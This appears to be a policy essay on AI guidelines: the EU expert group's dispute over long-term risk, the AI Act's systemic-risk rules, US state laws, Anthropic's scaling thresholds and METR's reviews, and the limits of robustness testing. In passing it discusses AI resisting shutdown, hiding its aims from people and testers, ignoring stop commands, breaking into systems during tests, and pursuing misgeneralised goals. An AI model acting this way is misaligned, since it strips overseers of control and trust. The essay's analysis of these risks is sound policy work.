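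Measurement also achieves little unless someone has the duty and power to act on the results. OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the GPT-4o update felt wrong before its release, but the company's procedure did not require it to delay the release. In Thailand, the research team could change the referral rule during the study. A clinic that buys such a system needs someone with the same authority after the researchers have left.

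## The dispute over long-term risk in trustworthy-AI guidelines

The Expert Group disagreed most about AI far more capable than anything available in 2019. According to Smuha, members argued about two possibilities until the last hour of their last meeting before adopting the guidelines. One was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can learn any intellectual task a person can. The other was an artificial moral agent, which reaches its own moral judgements and acts on them. Most members accepted that someone should assess long-term risks, but they could not agree on whether these two possibilities were such risks.

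Commenters in the public consultation split the same way. Smuha calls this the "most blatant example" of a topic on which they contradicted each other.

### The passage in the draft and in the final text

In its December 2018 draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI put "potential longer-term concerns" last in a list of five critical concerns, after identification without consent, covert AI, citizen scoring and autonomous weapons. The group warned that the passage was "highly controversial" among its members and asked the public for comments.

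The passage argues that AI was still limited to single domains, but that over a longer period one could identify dangers that were speculative, perhaps very improbable, and potentially very harmful. A risk assessment should therefore keep them in view, and someone should invest in reducing the uncertainty about them. The draft gives three examples and explains each in a footnote:

- Artificial consciousness could create large amounts of suffering in machines, which might then need rights of their own.
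- Artificial moral agents could make it hard to keep people responsible for what machines do.
- AGI that improves itself without supervision could lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had built those values in carefully, because nothing would guarantee that its goals survived each redesign.

The third example fits Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness, with the system's aims as the target and the system's changes to itself as the modifier.

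The final text of April 2019 keeps the heading and much of the reasoning, but makes nearly every part weaker or shorter.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the document | The chapter on ethical purpose | A closing section of examples, after the checklist |
| State of AI | Domain-specific; experts must specify its targets | The same |
| Examples | Three, in the main text | Five, in a footnote: the original three (with AGI in general), superintelligence and "transformative AI" |
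| Why they might be dangerous | A footnote on each | No explanation |
| Disagreement | A warning that members did not agree, and a request for comments | A footnote saying that some see these as concerns and many others think them unrealistic |
| Probability and harm | Perhaps very low probability; possibly very high harm | High impact; uncertain developments |
| What to do | Invest in reducing uncertainty | Carry out "regular assessments" |

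The final text lists more examples than the earlier version but doesn't explain why anyone worries about them. It also replaces investment with assessment, which matters because an assessment may only summarise existing knowledge, while investment could pay for new research. Neither version specifies an amount, a responsible body or a date.

The draft weakened its case for research by saying that science cannot compute the probability of a "black swan", which it describes as an event so rare that perhaps nobody has observed it. If that were strictly true, money spent on reducing the uncertainty might achieve little. The final text says that such probabilities can usually be estimated only with high uncertainty, which leaves room for better estimates.

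Research can be worth paying for even when the danger is unlikely. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a future kind of AI will cause €1 trillion of damage, and that precautions costing €50 billion would prevent it. The expected damage is €10 billion, so the precautions are not worth buying on this calculation. But suppose research could establish beforehand whether the damage would happen. Governments would then pay the €50 billion only in the 1% of cases where they needed to, at an expected cost of €0.5 billion. The research would be worth up to €9.5 billion. (All these figures are invented.)

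This argument should appeal even to someone who considers AGI very unlikely. It fails for someone who puts the chance at practically zero, or who thinks research could not give a reliable answer in time.

The passage would have had little direct effect on developers in either version, because it was never part of the draft's ten requirements or the final text's seven. The clause in the final robustness requirement that ties safety measures to a system's capabilities requires more of developers than the deleted footnotes did. The cuts probably mattered most for research and for how seriously readers took the subject.

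### Metzinger's and Häggström's objections

The best-known critic from inside the group is Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, who wrote about the guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* when they came out in April 2019. In the extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he calls the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and says they ignore long-term risks. He also calls them "a compromise of which I am not proud" but the best in the world on the subject, and says the United States and China had nothing comparable.

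The guidelines still contain a paragraph on long-term risks, so saying that they ignore these risks is an exaggeration. Metzinger is more precise in another part of the article, quoted by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. He praises the guidelines' legal basis in European values and finds their abstract principles at least acceptable, but says that the normative substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies has been destroyed. This criticism is fair for long-term risks, because the final text doesn't explain the dangers and recommends little action on them.

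Like other critics of the word "trustworthy", Metzinger thinks it can apply only to people. He adds that an untrustworthy company or government will use good, robust AI to behave unethically more effectively. He is right that robustness alone can make a bad actor more dangerous. The Expert Group's framework partly addresses this by also requiring AI to be lawful and ethical, but an actor that ignores those two requirements can still benefit from the work done to make AI robust.

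Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine on higher education, asked him whether insisting on ethical standards might be the wrong direction. He said no and called the basic European idea exactly right.

Häggström had commented on the draft in January 2019 and later worked with Metzinger on text that the group rejected for the final version, so neither man was a neutral observer. Häggström shared Metzinger's disappointment but also endorsed his praise.

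### Who opposed the passage?

Metzinger blames industry for much of what went wrong. He uses the term "ethics washing" for companies holding ethical debates to delay or prevent regulation. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines* (2019), report on interviews with him and other members. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked for the online retailer Zalando, to propose "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pressed to have the term removed from the whole document. Ursula Pachl, who represented a consumer organisation, gave a similar account. She singled out the head of the trade association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment.

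On long-term risk, however, the two opponents whom Klöver and Fanta name are both academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Klöver and Fanta report that both threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in the document, but do not quote either of them on this. They also wrongly say that the section "disappeared completely" except for a footnote.

Smuha writes that on the most controversial points, including AGI, the divisions often did not follow the stakeholder groups at all, which supports the view that this was not simply a conflict between industry and everyone else. She coordinated the process she describes, but her account is consistent with the two names that Klöver and Fanta give. A member who disagreed could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion. None did, although the first page of the guidelines states that members do not necessarily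 agree with every statement.

The charge of ethics washing is hard to test because nobody knows how quickly regulation would have come without the guidelines. Some evidence counts against it. In its June 2019 policy recommendations, the same group, with the same industry members, asked the EU to consider binding rules on traceability, auditing and oversight before release for AI with a significant impact on people's lives. The EU adopted the AI Act five years later. The debate did not prevent the law, though it may have delayed it or weakened parts of it.

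### Reasons for leaving long-term risk out

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours wider use of AI, argued in its *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the guidelines should exclude the passage's concerns because they were so speculative as to be "closer to science fiction than science". It quoted a robotics executive who thought a scientist was about as likely to build Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, as to accidentally build the space station out of Lego. If the group kept the passage, the centre wanted it to add a matching one on the long-term benefits of unforeseeable advances.

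This objection was part of the centre's broader complaint that the whole draft was too negative. The centre argued that unsupported claims of harm would make the public less willing to accept AI and so delay its benefits. It wanted the group to separate proven problems from speculative ones.

In a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, two years before the group existed, Floridi called human-like AI logically possible but "utterly implausible" and wrote that worrying about it distracted people from real evils. The essay shows that one could oppose the passage on philosophical grounds, but it is not evidence of what he said in the group's meetings.

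The comparison with science fiction is a poor argument because it shows only that an idea is unfamiliar. Häggström (2024) points out in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that a moon landing in 1969 would have seemed like science fiction to someone in 1920, as would GPT-4's abilities in 2023 to someone in 2017. The centre's request to separate proven from speculative harms is much more reasonable, though the draft had already called its long-term concerns speculative.

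A practical argument for leaving long-term risk out of the guidelines would have been better. The Commission wanted guidance that developers could apply, and a company that makes an X-ray classifier does not need guidance on artificial consciousness. On this view, long-term risk belongs in a separate document for the few organisations that might build systems that pose it, and for the governments that oversee those organisations. But it was unclear in 2019 how soon such organisations would exist, so leaving the subject out also carried a risk.

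The request for a passage on benefits is also fair. The final guidelines list opportunities alongside the concerns, in fields such as health and education, but these are near-term uses. To decide how fast AI should develop, governments need forecasts of its long-term benefits as well as its harms.

### Does one risk distract from another?

The dispute has since grown far beyond the Expert Group. Häggström describes two research communities, "AI ethics" and "AI safety". AI ethics concentrates on harms from existing systems, such as bias, misinformation, loss of privacy and energy use, while AI safety concentrates on whether people could lose control of much more capable AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety, had thought the two terms meant roughly the same thing until he learned that the communities "despise each other".

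Many people on the ethics side want less discussion of catastrophe. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, dismissed existential risk from AI as a "ghost story". AlgorithmWatch, a German group that investigates automated decisions, took a related position in September 2025, prioritizing accountability over speculation. The group has objected to the guidelines since the consultation on the draft. Its *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* rejects trustworthy AI as a framework.

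Häggström expected people on both sides to call for the other community to stand back, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He places himself on the safety side, so a critic might read the same exchanges differently. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called the replacement of humans by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias, but added that people must confront bias urgently.

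Whether coverage of catastrophic risk reduces coverage of present harms depends on how much total coverage grows. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month on the risks of AI, 20 about catastrophe and 80 about present harms, and the number about catastrophe then rises to 60. If the total stays at 100, articles on present harms fall to 40. If the new interest raises the total to 160, they rise to 100. Present harms lose coverage only if the total is below 140.

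The available studies suggest that public attention to AI risk is not fixed:

- Grunewald (2023) examined several measures of attention and funding for AI ethics after open letters on catastrophic risk made headlines that spring. Most rose substantially over the rest of the year. But GPT-4 had also just come out, and interest in everything to do with AI was growing, so the letters may not have caused the rise.
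- Friedrich (2023) ran an experiment in which people who first met concerns about AI safety became more supportive of work on problems in AI ethics.
- Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

The experiments are stronger evidence than the trend data because the researchers controlled what people saw. However, they measured opinions shortly afterwards, not how a ministry divides its budget or a parliament its time. The Expert Group had nine months and a limited number of meetings, so discussing AGI left less time for other topics. Discussing catastrophe may therefore displace other work in a drafting committee even if it does not reduce public concern about bias.

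### Should guidelines cover both?

Even if the amount of attention were fixed, whether guidelines should leave out catastrophe would also depend, as Häggström says, on whether the danger is real. His case for taking it seriously rests on two premises. The first is that people can build a machine far better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world, and may do so fairly soon. He argues that evolution produced human intelligence by a crude search, so it would be strange if no better design existed. The second is that such a machine may pursue goals that conflict with human welfare unless its developers prevent this.

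Two further claims support the second premise. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a machine could be highly intelligent without being benevolent. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, almost any goal gives a machine reasons to avoid being switched off, acquire resources, and hide its aims from people who would object to them.

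The philosophers Müller and Cannon objected in 2021 that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out, in the standard example, that killing people to make more paperclips is wrong. Häggström replies that this confuses facts with values, because a machine could know that people consider the killing wrong without caring. He accepts that none of this is as certain as a mathematical theorem.

The argument makes the danger plausible but does not show how probable it is, and the premise about timing is the hardest to assess. The claim about shutdown matters most for robustness guidelines, because fallback plans assume that the system will not resist being shut down. If even a weak version of instrumental convergence holds for capable agents, developers have to test that assumption, whether or not they expect a catastrophe.

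Other critics, including CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, object to longtermism, the moral theory behind some of this work. Longtermism gives great weight to the effects of present actions on the very large number of people who may live in the future. A common worry is that such large numbers could outweigh any harm to people alive today. Häggström still considers the core longtermist argument valid but has become less keen to use it in public. He says it is simpler to point out that people now alive could die within years.

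A rough calculation shows that the case for reducing catastrophic risk need not depend on future generations. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants. A measure that reduced the chance of a catastrophe killing all of them by one in 10,000 would save 45,000 lives in expectation. If a government valued each life at €3 million, it should be willing to pay up to €135 billion for the measure. Criticism of longtermism does not affect this argument. However, nobody can show that a given measure would reduce the chance by one in 10,000, or at all.

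Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, want both kinds of risk on the agenda. They recommend separating the evaluation of a particular risk from the politics of risk, which includes who gains influence when a risk becomes prominent. They warn that otherwise neither kind may be managed properly. This distinction would have helped in 2019, because whether companies used the guidelines to delay regulation is a political question, separate from how likely AGI is to be dangerous.

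Stix and Maas (2021) propose an "incompletely theorized agreement", which suits a committee even better because members can agree on a policy while disagreeing about the ultimate reasons for it. The clause linking safety measures to capability may be an example, since a member worried about superintelligence and a member worried about faulty medical software could both accept it. Independent audits, incident reports and a tested way to stop a system are useful in both cases, and guidelines can require them without settling the argument about AGI.

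This approach leaves out measures that only one side sees a reason for, such as research into whether a model could hide its aims during testing, or a halt to development above some level of capability. It also does not help decide how to divide a fixed budget. A guideline that covers both kinds of risk still has to specify which systems need the extra precautions, so that a small company with a harmless product does not have to assess extinction risk.

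### The premises that time has tested

Both versions of the passage assume that AI is "still domain-specific", which was broadly true in 2019 but is false now. A single model can write software, discuss a patient's symptoms and resolve open conjectures in geometry. The claim that experts precisely specify the system's targets is equally outdated. Ordinary users now set an AI agent's task in a sentence or two, and OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o showed that even a leading developer may not get the behaviour it meant to train.

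The draft also placed its three examples in "the very distant future", a description that now fits some of them better than others. There is still no widely accepted theory for determining whether a machine is conscious. Whether current models are artificial moral agents depends on the definition. Some refuse requests on ethical grounds, which looks like acting on a moral judgement, but their developers trained them to do so, and the draft counted only judgements that a system generates itself. Developers already use AI to help build its successors. This falls short of the unsupervised process in the draft as long as people direct the work, but it is no longer a distant prospect.

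Häggström cites a detailed estimate from 2020 that put the median date for AI able to transform society about three decades away. By 2024, he writes, estimates were often below ten years. He therefore wants to drop the term "long-term" for these risks, because it invites confusion about something many experts expect within the decade. This is a good point, but short forecasts can also be wrong, and the dates in most of those he cites have not yet passed. Guidelines could avoid the problem by classing risks by severity and strength of evidence, and leaving out the expected date.

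General-purpose AI arrived sooner than many of Metzinger and Häggström's opponents expected. This weakens the argument that its risks were too remote to discuss, but does not show that such AI will escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the catastrophic scenarios were very unlikely, and argued only that people should not ignore them.

The change strengthens the case for the "regular assessments" called for in the final text. The Expert Group described the guidelines as a living document but never revised them before finishing its work in 2020. The closest equivalent to such an assessment is now the International AI Safety Report, a separate project that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain. It covers malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, so it addresses present and future harms together.

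## Separate rules for catastrophic risk from the most capable models

The Expert Group called for regular assessments of long-term risk but made nobody responsible for them. AI developers and legislators have since written separate rules for large-scale harm from the most capable models. These rules apply to a model because of what it can do or how much computation went into it, regardless of its use, whereas Article 15 and the other product requirements depend on what an AI system is used for, such as reading X-rays. A clause in the European guidelines had already tied safety measures to capability, but it named no dangers and set no thresholds.

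### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately from high-risk systems, and its strictest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk". A systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

- it is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models;
- it significantly affects the EU market, either because the model is so widely used or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole;
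- it can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

This definition covers more than catastrophes. A model that led thousands of employers to reject the same kinds of applicant could meet all three conditions without injuring anyone.

Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of training text. A hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which exceeds the threshold. Its provider would have two weeks to notify the European Commission and could argue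 that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its test results or number of users.

The main advantage of this figure is that a developer can calculate it before training begins. But it becomes a worse guide to capability as training methods improve. If developers needed only a third as much computation each year to reach the same capability, a model as capable as the invented one would need 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations two years later, and the presumption would not apply to it. The definition of high-impact capabilities has a related weakness. It compares a model with the most advanced ones, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is no less dangerous once better models exist.

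Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including by attacking them, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the models and their hardware against security breaches. Cybersecurity under Article 15 is mainly meant to stop attackers from making the X-ray classifier err, while under Article 55 it must also prevent the theft of a model that works perfectly.

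These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, while the high-risk rules do not apply yet. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

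### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is as general as Article 15, but developers already have a detailed guide to it. Thirteen independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and a provider can demonstrate compliance through the code or in another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only this chapter. As of January 2026, Meta had declined to sign, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed.

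Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. In 2019 the Expert Group disagreed about whether AGI was a risk worth explaining, but six years later developers agreed to analyse how people might lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model.

A developer that follows the chapter works in this order:

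1. It writes a framework that sets out its risk thresholds and planned safeguards.
2. It identifies the model's systemic risks, including any beyond the four.
3. It describes how each could cause harm, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm.
4. It compares the results with acceptance criteria that it set in advance.
5. If every risk is acceptable, it may release the model and must report its reasoning to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Otherwise it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again, or holds the model back.
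6. After release, it monitors the model and reports serious incidents.

The acceptance criteria have to be measurable, refer to capabilities and include a safety margin. Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if it enables novices to complete 50% of the steps in a dangerous laboratory procedure, and sets a margin of 10 percentage points. The developer then has to act at 40%, so a model that enables novices to complete 43% of the steps needs the safeguards.

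As with the X-ray classifier's minimum sensitivity, the developer chooses the figure and can choose a lenient one. Outside evaluators are a partial check. The code requires them unless the model is about as safe as one that has already complied, or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The public sees much less than the AI Office, because developers only have to publish summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

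### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk much more narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it.

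New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the legislature amended it to follow California's definition. Illinois's SB 315 is similar to both laws. A definition based on single incidents leaves out harm that accumulates. If a chatbot persuaded people in separate conversations to stop taking essential medicine and 60 of them died, California's law would not count the deaths as a catastrophe.

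California's law covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's figure, so the hypothetical model above would be covered in Europe but not in California. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This last duty matters because the EU's rules, which apply to models placed on the market, may not cover one that a company keeps for its own research.

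The state laws differ mainly in reporting and auditing. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours from January 2027. Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 large developers there will need an independent audit every year, which no other state requires. An audit can establish whether a company followed its framework, but a company with a weak framework could pass.

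The penalties are modest. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York can seek the same for a first violation. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2% of revenue, compared with 3% or more in the EU.

### China's single framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published by a national cybersecurity standards committee in September 2025, covers trustworthiness and loss of control in one document. This version added a principle calling for trustworthy application and the prevention of loss of control. It discusses ordinary faults, such as poor robustness and unreliable outputs, as well as the possibility that AI could one day acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for power.

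The framework grades risk by a system's application, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. An X-ray classifier could therefore rank high because it is used in medicine, and a general-purpose agent because of its capabilities. This is a sensible way to compare the two, but "level of intelligence" is much harder to measure than training computation. The framework is also only guidance, so developers are not legally required to follow it.

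### Capability thresholds in developers' own policies

The legal rules draw heavily on policies that developers wrote for themselves. Under such a policy, a developer measures a model's dangerous capabilities, and if the model crosses a set threshold, the developer must add stronger safeguards before releasing it. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks.

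Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards for this threshold include filters, access controls and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. Other thresholds cover new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research. The policy uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. An accident that killed 60 people would therefore probably not be catastrophic under the policy, although it would be under California law.

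Crossing a threshold used to have firmer consequences. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy a potentially catastrophic model without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, the company divided its safeguards into those it plans to adopt regardless of what its competitors do and stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit to following" the stronger ones "unilaterally".

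Anthropic's reason is that the overall risk depends on every developer. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one each have half the market, and the chance of a catastrophe would be 1% if the careful one supplied the whole market and 3% if the careless one did. With equal shares, we can put the chance at 2%. If the careful developer stops and its customers switch to the careless one, the chance rises to 3%. The argument is valid on these assumptions, but it is convenient for any company that considers itself the careful one. It also fails if stopping would slow the others down or persuade governments to act.

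### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

The threshold for automated research has had the hardest test so far. A developer whose AI speeds up its research could reach other dangerous capabilities before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automation.

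Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year improves computation and algorithms by a combined factor of 9, so a year at double speed improves them by a factor of 81. The rate has to be double both the fastest sustained rate in the company's past and the rate it would now expect without significant help from AI.

In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about risk.

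In the public version of its next risk report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research by less than a factor of 2. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

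METR also made its own estimate. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, with access to internal data, and interviewed employees. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, they concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

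| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Progress since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same comparison with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

These figures cannot establish whether Anthropic had passed a threshold of exactly 2, and the choice of baseline matters as much as the measurement. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, progress would have been about 1.18 times its old rate, so the current rate is only 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6, times what it would have been. The policy makes both comparisons, and by this rough calculation the observed acceleration is close to a doubling of the old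 rate but well short of a doubling of the rate without AI.

On 9 November Anthropic said in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, the company announced that it had met the threshold anyway, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

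Acting on an expected acceleration makes sense because benchmarks measure finished models. By the time they show an acceleration, the research behind it is months old. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But a forecast is harder to dispute than a measurement, and Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much faster it expects progress to become, or when.

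### Who decides, and what outsiders can check

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. A risk report needs approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with the risks from other developers.

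A report must have outside review if it covers a model over the automated-research threshold and its redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusion themselves. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report, and they can object if the public version is misleading.

METR was a fairly independent check. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR could publish its main conclusions and report that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that this information could help other developers speed up. That is a serious reason, because a description of how AI accelerates research might spread the danger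 that the threshold is meant to control. A hospital that publishes its classifier's sensitivity does not run this risk. Even so, outsiders have to trust METR's judgement, and METR had access because Anthropic invited it.

Meeting the threshold calls for the safeguards in Anthropic's plan, which include logging all critical AI development, using AI to check the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models, testing the models' alignment, and running ambitious security research projects. Another safeguard is to become better at finding jailbreaks than the participants in its public reward programmes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed a version of this goal for its biological weapons filters in October 2026. None of the company's own planned measures requires it to stop training or releasing models.

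Anthropic went further than its plan on 30 November. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This is a costly step for a company that sells access to its models. But the pause does not stop Anthropic from using those models in its own research, where the danger behind this threshold arises.

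In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive proposes legislation that would go further than current law (Amodei, 2026). It would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access. It would also limit how fast AI may improve itself and pace the development of the most capable models. Under such a law, someone other than the developer could decide whether a threshold had been met.

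### The product model and the capability model

The X-ray classifier and Anthropic's research threshold are examples of two different ways to regulate AI. The EU's systemic-risk rules are closer to the second.

| | Product rules | EU systemic-risk rules | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is assessed | A system in its intended use | A general-purpose model, whatever its use | Models, and the pace of research |
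| Trigger | The use or product is on a list | 10<sup>25</sup> operations or a Commission decision | A capability or rate of progress, observed or expected |
| Evidence | Performance tests and technical documents | Capability tests, risk scenarios and tests of safeguards | The same, plus internal data and forecasts |
| Who decides | The provider, with an outside body for some products | The provider, but the Commission can intervene | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
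| What the public can check | Declared accuracy and robustness | Summaries, in some cases | Redacted reports and outside reviews |

Catastrophic risk differs from other AI risks most in the evidence available. A manufacturer can test its classifier on 1,000 pneumonia patients and count the mistakes, but nobody can count catastrophes this way, so developers argue from several claims together. The misalignment part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains eight such claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. If one of these claims is wrong, the conclusion may be wrong too, even if every test result is accurate.

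### Should one framework cover both?

The best reason for separate rules is that product rules need a known use. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes what risk management for a high-risk system must consider, including the users' training, the intended surroundings and foreseeable misuse. The maker of an X-ray classifier can describe all of these, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot, because its customers include hospitals, schoolchildren and software companies. Some harm can also happen before a product exists, as when AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026. Separate rules also mean that makers of narrow products don't have to assess loss of control.

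But separate rules leave gaps. A companion chatbot that makes a teenager more isolated may fall under neither the rules for high-risk uses nor those for catastrophic risk. Two assessments can also miss a risk from an agent that moves a hospital's patient records, even if both are done well. The model's developer tests whether the model accepts being shut down, but does so without the hospital's databases and permissions. The hospital tests the agent on its own records, but cannot see most of the developer's results. If an update makes the model more likely to work around a stop command, the developer and the hospital may each assume that the other has checked for this.

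Dhiman finds that companies duplicate their controls and blur who is accountable when they treat the AI Act, NIST's framework and the international standard on AI management as separate projects. He recommends keeping a single set of controls and evidence but assessing them separately under each framework. A voluntary certificate, for example, cannot replace a legal assessment. He also warns that all three frameworks are falling further behind general-purpose models and agents, so merging them would not close the gap by itself.

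Sharing evidence between the two sets of rules while keeping their decisions separate seems better than fully merging or fully separating them. The hospital should not have to judge whether a model could help build a weapon, and the AI Office has no reason to set the sensitivity of an X-ray classifier. The AI Act already requires model developers to tell companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limitations. For the records agent, that information should include how the model behaved in shutdown tests, and the developer should repeat those tests and send the new results before each update. If the agent ignores a stop command in the hospital, the incident report should go to both the model's developer and the company that sold the agent.

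## What robustness testing can and cannot show about catastrophic risk

The developer of the hospital's records agent could repeat its shutdown tests before every update and get a perfect result each time. That would be good evidence that the agent stops on command in conditions like those tested, but much weaker evidence that neither it nor a more capable successor could ever take part in a catastrophe. A system can robustly pursue the wrong goal, fail too rarely for tests to detect, behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, or do harm only in combination with other systems. Each of these limits on testing has at least a partial remedy.

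### Robust pursuit of the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for a goal its developers did not intend. This can happen even if they rewarded the right thing in training. In the standard example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which it starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and reaches a coin (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). Its only reward was for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end, often without collecting it.

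In training, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" required the same actions, so the agent earned the same reward for either. Testing it on thousands of new levels would not have distinguished the two goals either, as long as the coin stayed at the end. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the agent is robust if the target is how often it finishes a level, but not if it is how often it collects the coin.

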